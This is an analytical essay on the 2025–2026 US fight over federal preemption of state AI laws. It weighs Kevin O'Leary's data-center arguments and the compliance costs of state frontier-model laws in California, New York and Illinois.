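# Kevin O'Leary and the case for a single federal AI standard over state laws

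## Federal preemption and the 2025 fight over state AI laws

Kevin O'Leary, a data center developer and an investor on television's *Shark Tank*, argues that American regulation is causing the United States to lose its lead over China in artificial intelligence (AI). People who want Congress to replace state laws on the development, sale or use of AI with one set of national rules also cite competition with China, but O'Leary mainly complains about the permits that data centers need. The dispute over state AI laws became a fight in Congress in 2025, and Congress had still not settled it in December 2026.

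### What preemption is

Federal preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law. It rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, under which valid federal law prevails over conflicting state law. Congress can preempt state law explicitly, by stating in a statute that states may not regulate some matter. Courts can also infer preemption when a state law conflicts with a federal one or when federal rules are thorough enough to occupy a whole field. Such a field usually covers only some of the laws that apply to a technology. In *AI Federalism*, Bullock (2025) gives the example of nuclear power, where courts held that the Atomic Energy Act displaced state laws on the construction and operation of plants, but many other state laws about the same plants stayed in force.

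The fight over AI has involved three instruments that differ considerably in strength. A moratorium stops states from enforcing AI laws for a set number of years, and Congress need not replace those laws. Under a preemptive federal standard, Congress writes national rules on a matter, such as how AI developers report accidents, and those rules displace state rules on the same matter. An executive order cannot void a state law, because the Supremacy Clause gives force to the Constitution, treaties and laws made by Congress, not to presidential orders. A president can direct the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court, put conditions on federal money where Congress allows it, and press agencies to use any preemptive power that statutes already give them.

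A national standard also has to settle whether states may go further than Congress did. A federal floor would let them. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a floor for AI developers in November 2026 that would keep state laws more protective than the federal bill and override weaker ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). A federal ceiling would stop states from going further, as federal law already does for medical devices by forbidding state requirements that differ from the federal ones. Only a ceiling produces a single federal standard in the strict sense, because under a floor a company that sells nationwide still has to follow the laws of every state with stricter rules.

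### The ten-year moratorium

On May 22, 2025, the House voted 215 to 214 to pass President Trump's tax and spending package, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act (Sullivan, 2025, *A Federal AI Power Move... without a Real Preemption Clause*). One provision would have barred states, counties and cities for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (Frazier and Thierer, 2025), a guide by two supporters of preemption, quotes the bill's broad definition of automated decision systems, which covered any process derived from machine learning, statistical modeling or data analytics that issues a score, classification or recommendation to influence or replace a human decision.

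The ban's exceptions would have let a state enforce laws that treated AI and comparable non-AI systems alike, such as an ordinary statute against deceptive business practices. A state could also have enforced laws whose main purpose and effect was to ease the use of AI, including laws to streamline licensing, permitting and zoning, and it could have charged reasonable, cost-based fees. But it would have lost the power to single AI out. Frazier and Thierer give the example of a state that amends its general privacy law so that only companies using AI models must carry out impact assessments. The general law would remain in force, but the state might be unable to enforce the amendment.

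Congress had preempted state rules before without replacing them with federal ones. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 barred states from regulating airlines' rates, routes and services while the federal government cut back its own rules in those areas. Bullock accepts that precedent but argues that the moratorium was broader. The 1978 law left states free to license pilots, zone airports and decide who pays for damaged luggage, whereas the moratorium covered nearly every law aimed at AI, in any setting. The comparison seems fair despite the moratorium's exceptions, which protected little besides general laws and laws favorable to AI.

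The moratorium was put in a budget bill because a procedure called reconciliation lets fiscal bills pass the Senate with a simple majority, while most other bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. But the Byrd Rule keeps provisions whose purpose is mainly non-budgetary out of reconciliation bills, and a flat ban on state laws looked vulnerable to it. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore rewrote the provision as a condition on money. According to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*, his June 5 text involved $500 million in new funds for the federal broadband program known as BEAD. States would have to observe a ten-year "temporary pause" to stay eligible for the additional money. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, concluded that this version complied with the Byrd Rule.

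Supporters argued that a "patchwork" of differing state AI rules was slowing American companies in the competition with China. Opposition was broad and bipartisan. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now* lists state legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors among the opponents. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, worried about the moratorium's effect on child safety and consumer privacy laws, and at the end of June she reached a compromise with Cruz. It shortened the moratorium from ten years to five and exempted certain laws, including Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which restricts the use of AI to copy a performer's voice without consent. Critics replied that even exempted laws could lose their exemption if they placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems.

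The deal lasted a weekend before Blackburn said there were "problems with the language" and joined Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, in an amendment to strike the whole provision. The Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1 after 4 a.m. on July 1. Brown and O'Brien (2025) reported for the Associated Press, in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*, that only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted no. Trump signed the package without the provision on July 4.

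The tally is a poor measure of how senators felt about preemption. Cruz voted to strike the moratorium after saying that the compromise could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had kept supporting it. Jim Steyer, whose children's advocacy group Common Sense Media opposed the moratorium, said that hours earlier it had looked as though it might survive. The vote did show that this provision, with no federal protections attached, could not keep enough support even in a Republican Senate once Blackburn withdrew hers. Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, promised to keep working for preemption.

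### The defense bill and the executive order

The next attempt came in November. By November 17, House Republican leaders were considering adding preemption to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill that Congress treats as must-pass. Trump took up the cause the next day in a Truth Social post calling for "one Federal Standard", as Alvarez (2025) recorded in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* for the Center for American Progress, a think tank that opposes preemption. On November 19, Republicans were again looking for support for language to block enforcement of state AI laws, according to Quinlan (2025) in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*.

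On November 24, before any text was public, Bullock wrote that the effort would probably fail. Outside reconciliation, Republicans needed about seven Democratic senators, and Bullock thought they would have to offer some substantive federal AI policy to win their votes. The effort failed. On December 11, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Its stated goal is a "minimally burdensome national standard", and it presents its other measures as a stopgap until Congress passes one.

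| Who must act | Task under the order | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney General | Set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws | 30 days |
| Secretary of Commerce | Publish a review that identifies "onerous" state AI laws and refers some to the Task Force | 90 days |
| Secretary of Commerce | Make states with such laws ineligible for BEAD's non-deployment funds, as far as federal law allows | 90 days |
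| Federal agencies | Assess whether they can condition discretionary grants on states not passing, or not enforcing, conflicting AI laws | None |
| Chairman of the Federal Communications Commission | Open a proceeding on a federal disclosure standard that would preempt conflicting state laws | 90 days after the Commerce review |
| Chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Explain when the federal ban on deceptive practices preempts state laws that make AI models alter truthful outputs | 90 days |
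| Two White House advisers | Draft a bill that preempts state AI laws in conflict with the order's policy | None |

None of the measures in the table ends a state law by itself. The Task Force has to persuade a judge that the law is invalid, for instance because it unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, and the funding measures can only make a law expensive to keep.

The order's exemptions apply only to the bill that the advisers draft. That bill may not propose to preempt otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, on a state government's own purchase and use of AI, or on computing and data-center infrastructure, apart from "generally applicable permitting reforms". Other topics could be added later. The Task Force could still sue over a child-safety law, and Commerce could still list one as onerous. The data-center exemption is the most relevant to a developer like O'Leary,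 because the legislation Trump asked for would leave most state rules on building such facilities in place.

Six months after the order, states were regulating AI more, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). The administration also put direct political pressure on Republican allies in states such as Florida and Utah, as MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) describes.

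Colorado is the clearest example of a state changing course. The order had criticized Colorado's 2024 AI Act, and the Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over it. Before any court ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a lighter, notice-based replacement on May 14, 2026. It is hard to say how much the lawsuits contributed, since Frazier and Thierer had listed Polis among the supporters of a moratorium a year earlier.

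On July 1, well past the 90-day deadline, the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a proposed policy statement. Its theory is that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted" to the extent that it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, responded that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. Broadband Breakfast reported that the statement was still a proposal at the end of November.

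### The federal bills of 2026

In its legislative framework of March 20, 2026, the White House asked Congress for the "minimally burdensome national standard" that the order had called for. The framework had no legal force of its own. Blackburn, who had brought down the moratorium, also released legislative text for a federal framework in 2026, covering consumer safety, children, platform liability and intellectual property.

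The draft that drew the most attention was bipartisan. On June 4, Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the 2025 moratorium, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes its main provisions as transparency, audits and federal preemption. eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* quotes Section 121, which would bar state and local laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years.

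The draft's preemption was seven years shorter than the moratorium and much narrower. A state law on how employers use hiring programs would seem to survive because it does not on its face regulate model development, though the 2025 House text would have covered it. In return, the draft imposed federal duties on developers, much as Bullock had expected any serious new attempt to do.

The bill still met resistance. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call (2026) that it would turn the current floor into a "federal ceiling". That description fits only laws on model development, where states could add nothing for three years. On June 16, more than 200 state legislators, 104 Democrats and 98 Republicans, asked Congress to remove the preemption, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan*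 (2026). The co-chairs of the House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, including California Democrat Ted Lieu, said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue", according to Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*.

Obernolte and Trahan then tried a smaller bill. On July 23, Obernolte and five original cosponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, a stand-alone measure drawn from the larger draft (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). It covers developers of the most advanced models, with duties that scale with the developer's size. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists those duties as model cards (public descriptions of a model), risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and continuing risk assessments.

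The bill would preempt state rules in nearly the same areas that it regulates. States could not place "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing or incident reporting. They could keep general laws, rules for the businesses and people who use AI, protections for minors, and rules on state procurement. A court that read "developer" broadly could shrink what the bill leaves to the states.

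By September the effort had stalled. Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described a Congress without consensus and a president still opposed to regulation.

The November midterm elections changed who will write the next version. Smith (2026) reported on December 7, in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, that Democrats are set to hold both chambers from January 2027. Trahan had already published an explanation of the FRONTIER Act on November 19. In it, she called for the floor described earlier, which would protect state laws more than the bill's own text does. Someone would have to decide when a state law counts as "more protective", which could be difficult where two laws require different things rather than different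 amounts of the same thing.

Trahan's version may not advance either. Axios predicted in June that a Democratic House would more likely start from the party's own framework than from her agreement with Obernolte. As of early December 2026, Congress had passed no statute that preempts state AI laws in general. Any bill the new majority passes will need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto. His 2025 executive order calls for a framework that forbids state laws that conflict with his policy, while a federal floor would let many of those laws stand.

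## What O'Leary has said and the argument it makes

O'Leary has made no known public statement on state AI laws, the 2025 moratorium, a single federal standard or Trump's December 2025 executive order. Any support he has for preemption can only be inferred from his wider argument, which is mostly about electricity, building permits and where investors put their money.

### His statements from 2023 to 2026

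O'Leary came closest to discussing AI rules themselves in 2023, when Fox Business' *Kevin O'Leary warns against putting 'harness' on AI* quoted him as saying that "the best regulator for AI is the market itself", because the technology is too expensive to advance without massive capital. He did not distinguish state rules from federal ones, and taken literally, the remark is an argument against both. It fits the 2025 moratorium better than it fits the audits and incident reports in the federal bills of 2026. But he said it in passing while discussing AI stocks, so it is weak evidence of what he thinks about bills that came years later.

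In 2025 he criticized the budget bill that carried the moratorium, but over a different provision. According to Mediaite's *‘Unfair and Un-American!’ Kevin O’Leary Shreds Trump-Backed ‘Big Beautiful’ Bill*, he said he had read the bill and objected to a section that gave the Internal Revenue Service up to nine years to audit small businesses over a tax credit for keeping employees. He was about to go to Capitol Hill to complain. When the host, Maria Bartiromo, listed the bill's benefits, including tax cuts and less red tape for small businesses, O'Leary said he agreed with all of them. Her list did not include the AI clause, so his answer was not an endorsement of the moratorium, and the article includes no comment from him on that clause.

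When O'Leary did talk about AI that year, he focused on energy. In a Fox Business interview that probably dates from May 2025, he argued that the United States should use untapped energy resources to run AI facilities and would otherwise lose the AI race to China, Sportskeeda reported. In a Fox News interview quoted in the Times of India's *Canadian billionaire Kevin O’Leary to US government*, he drew a lesson from Europe, claiming that its governments made their rules so onerous after the Second World War that investors and innovators left for the United States. He contrasted Europe with the United Arab Emirates, which he ranked third in the world in AI. He also criticized American limits on the export of AI chips and said that selling the chips even to rivals would strengthen American dominance. Those limits are federal, so at least part of his complaint about American regulation is not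 about state laws.

On December 7, 2025, Benzinga's *Kevin O'Leary, Jensen Huang Warn US Falling Behind China In Data Center Construction* (2025) reported an X post in which O'Leary wrote, "I'm deeply involved in the data-center sector," and said that permits take years while China builds a data center every month. On Fox News that month, he said that China was "kicking our heinies in advancing AI". Fox News' *Kevin O’Leary sounds alarm as China surges ahead on AI* reports his comparison that China's leader can have a 1.4-gigawatt facility built in 11 months, while a developer in North America faces seven years of permitting. These numbers measure different things, because the 11 months is construction time and the seven years is the wait before construction starts.

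Trump was pressing for preemption at the same time. On December 8, the day after Benzinga's article, he wrote that there "must be only One Rulebook" for AI, according to LexisNexis' *Will Trump’s Executive Order Stifle State Efforts to Regulate AI?* (2025). He signed the executive order three days later. O'Leary had an obvious opportunity to bring up state AI laws, but he discussed only permits and power in the remarks that Benzinga and Fox News reported.

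Around New Year 2026, O'Leary responded to Senator Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, who had called for a data-center moratorium. According to Benzinga's *Kevin O'Leary Says He Loves Bernie Sanders*, he praised Sanders as a master of the sound bite, then said a pause would mean "surrendering leadership". He argued that if the United States stopped building, the investment would go elsewhere and China would gain the most, including in autonomous weapons that it could use against Taiwan.

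By April 2026 O'Leary was in Washington to press for looser restrictions on data centers. In Scripps News' *'They're our adversary'*, he said competition with China was "the only reason" he was pursuing the work. He also said critics were describing old technology, and that data centers now use less water than they did ten years ago.

O'Leary faced his longest public questioning in May, when the conservative commentator Tucker Carlson interviewed him about a data center he wants to build in Box Elder County, Utah. Carlson asked why Utah taxpayers should subsidize a private business whose tenants would be some of the richest companies in the world. O'Leary replied that tax breaks were normally needed to win a project, and that without them Utah would lose 10,000 construction jobs and 2,000 permanent ones from the first phase. Deseret News (2026) reported that he also predicted AI processing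 at the site would lead to "millions" of further jobs, but conceded that nobody yet knows what those jobs will be. He pointed to cars, television and the internet as technologies that people had feared and later profited from. Carlson's best point, about consent, was that a developer who takes public money should expect the public to have a view and should take its complaints seriously. O'Leary answered that elected officials had approved the project.

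He was less careful about his opponents, tying two Utah organizations, Alliance for a Better Utah and Elevate Strategies, to the Chinese Communist Party in media appearances that spring. Fortune (2026) reported in July on a lawsuit over these statements that names both O'Leary and the Fox News Network. Dina (2026), in *Kevin O’Leary admits he ‘screwed up’ his giant Utah data centre plan*, notes that he offered no evidence that Chinese money was behind the opposition. The accusation extends his usual argument and makes it harder to test, because local objections can't count against building if they are a Chinese operation.

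O'Leary described the stakes most clearly in June, when he told Fox News that the country with the best AI will have the best economy and the best military, and will "win all the wars" because robots will fight them. On LinkedIn the same month, he complained that developers now face "a plethora of misinformation" wherever they announce a data center, and he named Michigan, West Virginia, Texas, Mississippi and Tennessee (O'Leary (2026), in *Kevin O'Leary on Data Center Misinformation*). By August he was also blaming business leaders for doing a poor job of explaining modern data centers, and he said that Chinese construction made him nervous, according to an interview summary in Fox News Radio's *THESE DUDES HAVE A PLAN* (2026). Within days, Dina reported that he had admitted he "really screwed this up" in Utah, where he agreed to cut the project from nine gigawatts to one.

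### From his case to preemption

O'Leary's statements do not add up to an argument for preemption on their own, but other people have supplied the missing steps. Put together in its strongest form, the argument has five premises:

1. **The country that leads in AI will have the strongest economy and military.** O'Leary said this in June 2026.
2. **Leadership in AI depends on computing capacity, and so on electricity and capital.** This is also O'Leary's. He told Fox News that "AI equals power", meaning electricity, and his 2023 remark was about the need for massive capital.
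3. **Capital avoids places with slow, heavy or uncertain rules.** O'Leary argues this from Europe's history and from American permits, though he talks about delay and burden much more than uncertainty.
4. **Differing state AI laws make American rules slow, heavy or uncertain.** This comes from Trump, from his AI adviser David Sacks and from OpenAI, the company that Sam Altman runs.
5. **Only a single federal standard can cure this.** Trump has said so repeatedly. O'Leary has not.

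If all five are true, Congress should replace state AI laws with one national set of rules.

Trump stated the fourth premise in a post on November 18, 2025, which said that state overregulation was threatening the investment in AI that drives American growth (Bloomberg Government's *Trump Urges Congress to Block State-Level AI Regulation*, 2025). When he signed the executive order, he added that China would "easily catch us" without a federal standard (Security Management's *Trump Signs AI Executive Order, Attempting to Penalize States’ Regulatory Efforts*). Sacks warned of a "patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" (torre.news' *Trump signs AI de-regulation order*, 2025). In March 2025, OpenAI had already asked the federal government, in its proposals for Trump's AI action plan, to preempt state laws that risked "bogging down innovation" (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption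 Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides*, 2025). Altman's own words may differ from the company's position.

O'Leary and Trump also disagree about who is ahead in the AI race. Trump wrote in December 2025 that the United States was beating every other country but could lose its lead because of state laws. O'Leary said the same month that China was well ahead. They may be talking about different things, because O'Leary's evidence is about power and construction while Trump was describing AI as a whole. If the United States is ahead in AI but behind in electricity, its problem is with its grid and permits, and changing the rules for AI models would not fix either.

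The argument is weakest between its third and fourth premises, because "rules" means something different in each. O'Leary's evidence that rules drive capital away concerns the approvals a developer needs before building. The fourth premise is about laws on how companies develop, sell or use AI. A state could have strict AI laws and fast permits, or the reverse. Even if everything O'Leary has said about seven-year waits is true, it would not show whether a law on hiring programs or model audits deters investment.

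A supporter of preemption could connect the two through O'Leary's prospective tenants. Deseret News lists Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta as the kind of company that would rent space in the Utah facility. If state AI laws make AI products more expensive to offer, or delay their release, those companies will earn less from AI and need less computing capacity. Developers would then build fewer data centers and, according to premise two, the country would fall behind. This argument is coherent and gives a data-center developer a reason to care about AI laws, but O'Leary has not made it. It also assumes that complying with state laws costs enough to change building plans worth tens of billions of dollars, which the other premises do not establish.

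The fifth premise has a separate problem, because O'Leary's reasoning supports a light standard but not a single one. His own example, Europe, already has the uniformity that American companies are asking for, since the European Union's AI Act applies one set of rules across its member countries. O'Leary would hardly call it a model. The executive order's proposed standard is both single and light, but Congress could write one that is national and demanding.

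Congress could even write the rule that O'Leary most dislikes, a moratorium on data centers. Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, introduced a bill for one in March 2026. O'Leary can build in another state if one state adopts such a pause, but a federal pause would prevent him from building anywhere in the country.

### Winner states and loser states

That possibility of going elsewhere is central to how O'Leary usually talks about the states. He has long sorted them into "winner" and "loser" states and praised the movement of capital out of the losers. He told Carlson that competition between states over tax incentives is the free market working as it should. A state can stop offering them, he said, but it will then be less competitive for new projects. He mentioned Texas and Mississippi as places he could build instead of Utah.

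On this view, differences between state rules are useful because investors can compare states, and a state that regulates badly loses jobs to its neighbors. The same reasoning seems to apply to AI laws. If Colorado's rules are foolish, AI companies will move to Texas, and Colorado's legislators will learn from the loss. Someone who believes this has no obvious reason to want Congress to set the same rules for every state.

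The best reply is that an AI company sells its model in every state, so it cannot escape one state's law by moving, as a data center developer can. A developer who moves a planned data center from Utah to Texas no longer needs Utah's permits. An AI company that moves its headquarters from Colorado to Texas must still follow Colorado's law on what it sells there, unless it gives up its Colorado customers. The state with the strict law therefore keeps the product and loses little, while companies and users elsewhere share the burden, so competition between states cannot restrain its legislature.

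Sacks made a similar point when he called AI an inherently interstate industry. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that AI is almost always a matter of interstate commerce and therefore a federal issue. Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce, the largest American business lobby, concludes that companies operating nationwide are in effect bound by the most restrictive state's law, wherever they are based.

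The strength of this reply depends on the law in question. A company usually trains one model for the whole country, so if one state requires an outside audit before release, the audit affects the version everyone uses. But if a state makes employers tell job applicants when a program has screened them, employers can comply in that state alone, as they already do with much of employment law. The interstate argument therefore supports preempting state rules on how developers build models, which is roughly what the June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act did. It gives much weaker support to something as broad as the 2025 moratorium.

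Crenshaw's point is also in tension with the complaint about a patchwork of state laws. If every company follows the strictest state's law nationwide, companies already have something close to one rule, and the objection is to its strictness and to one state's legislators having written it. The patchwork complaint is stronger where state laws require different things, such as two incompatible forms of the same report, because then no single state's law is the strictest and a company has to satisfy each one separately.

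This reply doesn't help with O'Leary's own complaint. It defends preemption against the charge of inconsistency by separating AI models from data centers, and all of O'Leary's evidence is about data centers. Competition between states can work for data centers because a state that delays a project loses the jobs and tax revenue itself. O'Leary's LinkedIn post complicates this point, because if developers meet the same opposition in Texas and Tennessee as in Michigan, moving to a friendlier state may not get them away from it. But the objections he listed in the post were about size, heat and water, which a federal standard for AI models would not address.

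A federal remedy for permits would be a separate measure from a single AI standard. Trump signed an order in July 2025 to speed up federal permitting for data centers. That order is much closer to what O'Leary asks for than Trump's December order on state AI laws.

### His financial interest

O'Leary stands to gain from much of what he recommends, and he says openly that he works in the industry. He chairs O'Leary Ventures and invests in data-center projects through a newer company, O'Leary Digital. In December 2024 O'Leary Ventures announced a plan for Wonder Valley, a data-center park in northwest Alberta that could require up to $70 billion of investment, according to Sportskeeda's *He’d be all over AI*. In May 2026, before he agreed to shrink the Utah project, *Shark Tank’s Kevin O’Leary wants to build a massive $100 billion data center* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that it would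 use more electricity in a year than the whole state. He also invested early in Nvidia, which makes chips used in data centers, and in 2023 he still described it as part of his portfolio's bet on semiconductors.

Much of these projects' value depends on public decisions. Deseret News described a package for Utah that would rebate all of the personal property tax on the data-center portion, return 80 percent of the real property tax on the computing campus to the developers, and cut the tax on energy use from 6 percent to 0.5 percent. Faster permits would also be valuable, since a developer who waits seven years has money tied up in land and planning but earns no rent.

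This is a good reason to check his numbers and doubt his stated motives. He told Scripps that competition with China is the only reason he builds data centers, but that is hard to accept because he promoted the Alberta plan by saying that such projects have "extremely attractive returns". Alberta is also an odd place to defend American leadership, although American companies could rent capacity there.

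His financial interest does not make the argument wrong. A developer is likely to know how long permits take, and a person can profit from a policy that is also good for the country. Whether China builds faster or capital avoids slow approvals does not depend on who makes the claim, so the first three premises would need the same evidence if they came from someone with no investments.

His interest as a data-center developer may better explain what he leaves out than what he says. He keeps returning to permits, power prices and tax breaks, which affect him directly. State AI laws apply first to the companies that would be his tenants, so preemption would help him only indirectly. He also benefits from differences between states when he bargains, since Utah has a reason to cut its taxes if he can build in Texas or Mississippi instead. A federal law that stopped states from outbidding one another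 for data centers would give his industry uniform national rules, but it would probably cost him money.

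## Do state laws hold back AI investment and data centers?

Supporters of preemption argue that differing state AI laws burden companies enough to reduce investment, and some have tried to estimate the burden.

### What a patchwork costs

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, made this case to a House subcommittee in September 2025. Thierer (2025), in *Submitted Statement of Adam Thierer*, counted more than 1,000 AI bills pending across the country, including almost 50 in California and over 130 in New York. His best point is that if dozens of states each define "high risk" AI or a "consequential decision" in their own way, a company may need a lawyer in each state just to find out whether a law covers its product. Thierer expects small firms to suffer most, because large ones can afford the paperwork.

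Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, was disappointed when Congress dropped the moratorium. Ng (2025) argued in *How The U.S. “One Big Beautiful Bill” Will Shape AI Regulation* that lobbyists find it easiest to win anti-competitive rules while a technology is new and poorly understood. He objected most to rules on AI models themselves, which he compared to holding a hammer's maker liable for what a buyer does with it. But he conceded that a blanket ten-year ban was perhaps "a step too far", and suggested a two-year ban covering only the most problematic proposals.

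The bill counts make the burden look much larger than it is. The US Chamber of Commerce counted over 1,100 AI bills introduced in 2025, but companies have to obey only the ones that pass. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted about 100 measures that states enacted or adopted that year. Some of those help the industry, such as Montana's "right to compute" law, which restricts the government's power to limit the use of computing resources. Two of Ng's own examples never became law as first written. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a 2024 bill on the safety of advanced models, and Texas legislators cut back their AI bill considerably before passing it. Companies do spend money on monitoring pending bills and lobbying over them, and they face uncertainty about which will pass, but the number of bills is a poor measure of compliance costs.

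The Chamber has also estimated losses in jobs and output, starting from a study of Colorado's 2024 AI Act by the Common Sense Institute, a free-enterprise research group. The study projected that the state would lose 40,000 jobs and $7 billion in output by 2030 because of the law. The Chamber used a commercial model of the economy to extend the study to the whole country (Crenshaw and Richards, 2025). In one simulation, Colorado's requirements slowed small businesses' AI investment by 0.17 percent and eliminated 92,000 jobs. In another, which applied the institute's projected 1 percent fall in productivity nationwide, the country lost up to 713,000 jobs and $53.7 billion in GDP by 2030.

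These are projections about a law that no company ever had to follow, since Colorado replaced it before its start date of June 30, 2026. They also don't measure the cost of a patchwork, which is the extra expense that comes from states having different laws. The Chamber simulated one strict law in force everywhere. If Congress adopted Colorado's 2024 rules as the single federal standard, the same model would presumably predict the same losses.

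The state and national figures are also hard to reconcile, and both depend heavily on assumptions. Colorado has less than 2 percent of the country's population, so scaling up its 40,000 lost jobs by population would give more than 2 million, about three times the Chamber's highest number. Part of the gap could be jobs that would move from Colorado to other states, which wouldn't be a loss for the country.

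The Chamber's evidence on small firms is more direct but still limited, because it comes from what owners expect to do rather than what they have done. In its survey, 65 percent of small businesses were concerned about litigation and compliance costs from conflicting state and local AI laws. A third said they would scale down their use of AI if they faced rules like those of Colorado and California, and another fifth would be less likely to use it at all.

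Crenshaw and Richards also cite nearly $16,000 a year in compliance costs for a small business in California, but that figure covers new privacy and cybersecurity requirements as well as rules on automated decisions. They warn that a local coffee shop owner would hesitate to use AI to expand across state lines. The California rules would affect few coffee shops, because the state's privacy act generally covers only businesses that have revenue above roughly $25 million, handle the data of at least 100,000 residents or households, or get most of their revenue from selling or sharing personal data.

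### One developer under three state laws

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 regulate the most advanced AI models. All three classify a company as a "large frontier developer" if it trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) and had revenue above $500 million the previous year. Only California's law is in force as of December 2026. New York's law and most of Illinois's take effect on January 1, 2027, but Illinois's requirements to publish a safety framework and undergo audits start in 2028.

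If the company loses control of its model and someone is injured, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) gives it 15 days from discovery to report the incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the text of the RAISE Act, allows 72 hours from when the company determines, or learns enough to reasonably believe, that an incident has occurred. Illinois also allows 72 hours. All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

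California and New York define a critical safety incident in almost the same words, and both require reports to include the same four items, which are the date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the company's internal use of the model. A company could therefore write one report within 72 hours and adapt it for each state. It would still have to send the report to four offices, because Illinois requires reports to both its emergency management agency and its attorney general.

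| Duty | California | New York | Illinois | Does meeting the strictest version satisfy the rest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Yes on timing, but each state needs its own filing |
| Publish a safety framework | Ten topics | The same ten, "in detail" | Ten topics, from 2028 | Largely, since one document could serve all three |
| Summarize risks from internal use | Quarterly, or on a schedule the company sets | Quarterly, or on a schedule the state accepts | Quarterly, or as agreed | Yes, with separate filings |
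| Hire an independent auditor | No | No | Every year, from 2028 | Only Illinois requires it |
| File an ownership statement and pay fees | No | Yes | Yes | No, the filings and payments add up |
| Run an anonymous channel for whistleblowers | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

None of these duties appears to require a developer to break one state's law to obey another's. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a de facto national standard, though it warns developers to plan for the differences. It overstates one difference by listing monthly updates to whistleblowers among Illinois's additions, since SB 53 already requires them.

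Illinois's audit requirement is the largest addition. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the company must give its auditor unredacted versions of what it publishes under the law, then publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. Illinois also requires the risk summaries to be in a machine-readable format. New York's additions are smaller. According to the Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, the company must file an ownership statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state, and pay a share of the regulator's costs.

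The state laws also allow Congress to reduce the duplication without preempting them. California and New York may each designate a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least equivalent to their own, and a developer that chooses to follow that rule also meets the state's reporting requirement. Illinois has a similar provision, but the federal standard would also have to match the state's rules on risk assessment and audits.

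The complaint about a patchwork is therefore fairly weak for these three laws. It is stronger for laws on how businesses use AI in hiring, lending or housing, because those laws affect many more companies and the differences in definitions that worry Thierer matter more there.

A data-center investor has no duties under any of the three laws just for owning the building. California and New York define a frontier developer as a person who has trained or started to train a frontier model, and Illinois uses the same approach. Some of the tenants O'Leary hopes to attract train such models, and they would have duties under the laws. Fines reach $1 million per violation in California and $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois, which is small compared with the cost of a large data center. Audits and staff time would add to that, but these costs seem unlikely to determine whether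 a tenant rents a gigawatt of capacity.

### Investment while states kept legislating

State AI laws do not appear to have crippled investment so far. California, New York and Illinois completed their laws on advanced models in 2025 and 2026. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together reported roughly $400 billion of capital spending in 2025, much of it on data centers. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026, according to the Bank of England's Financial Stability Report, cited by Reuters in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026). In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman expects the American data-center buildout to rank among the largest peacetime investment booms in the country's history.

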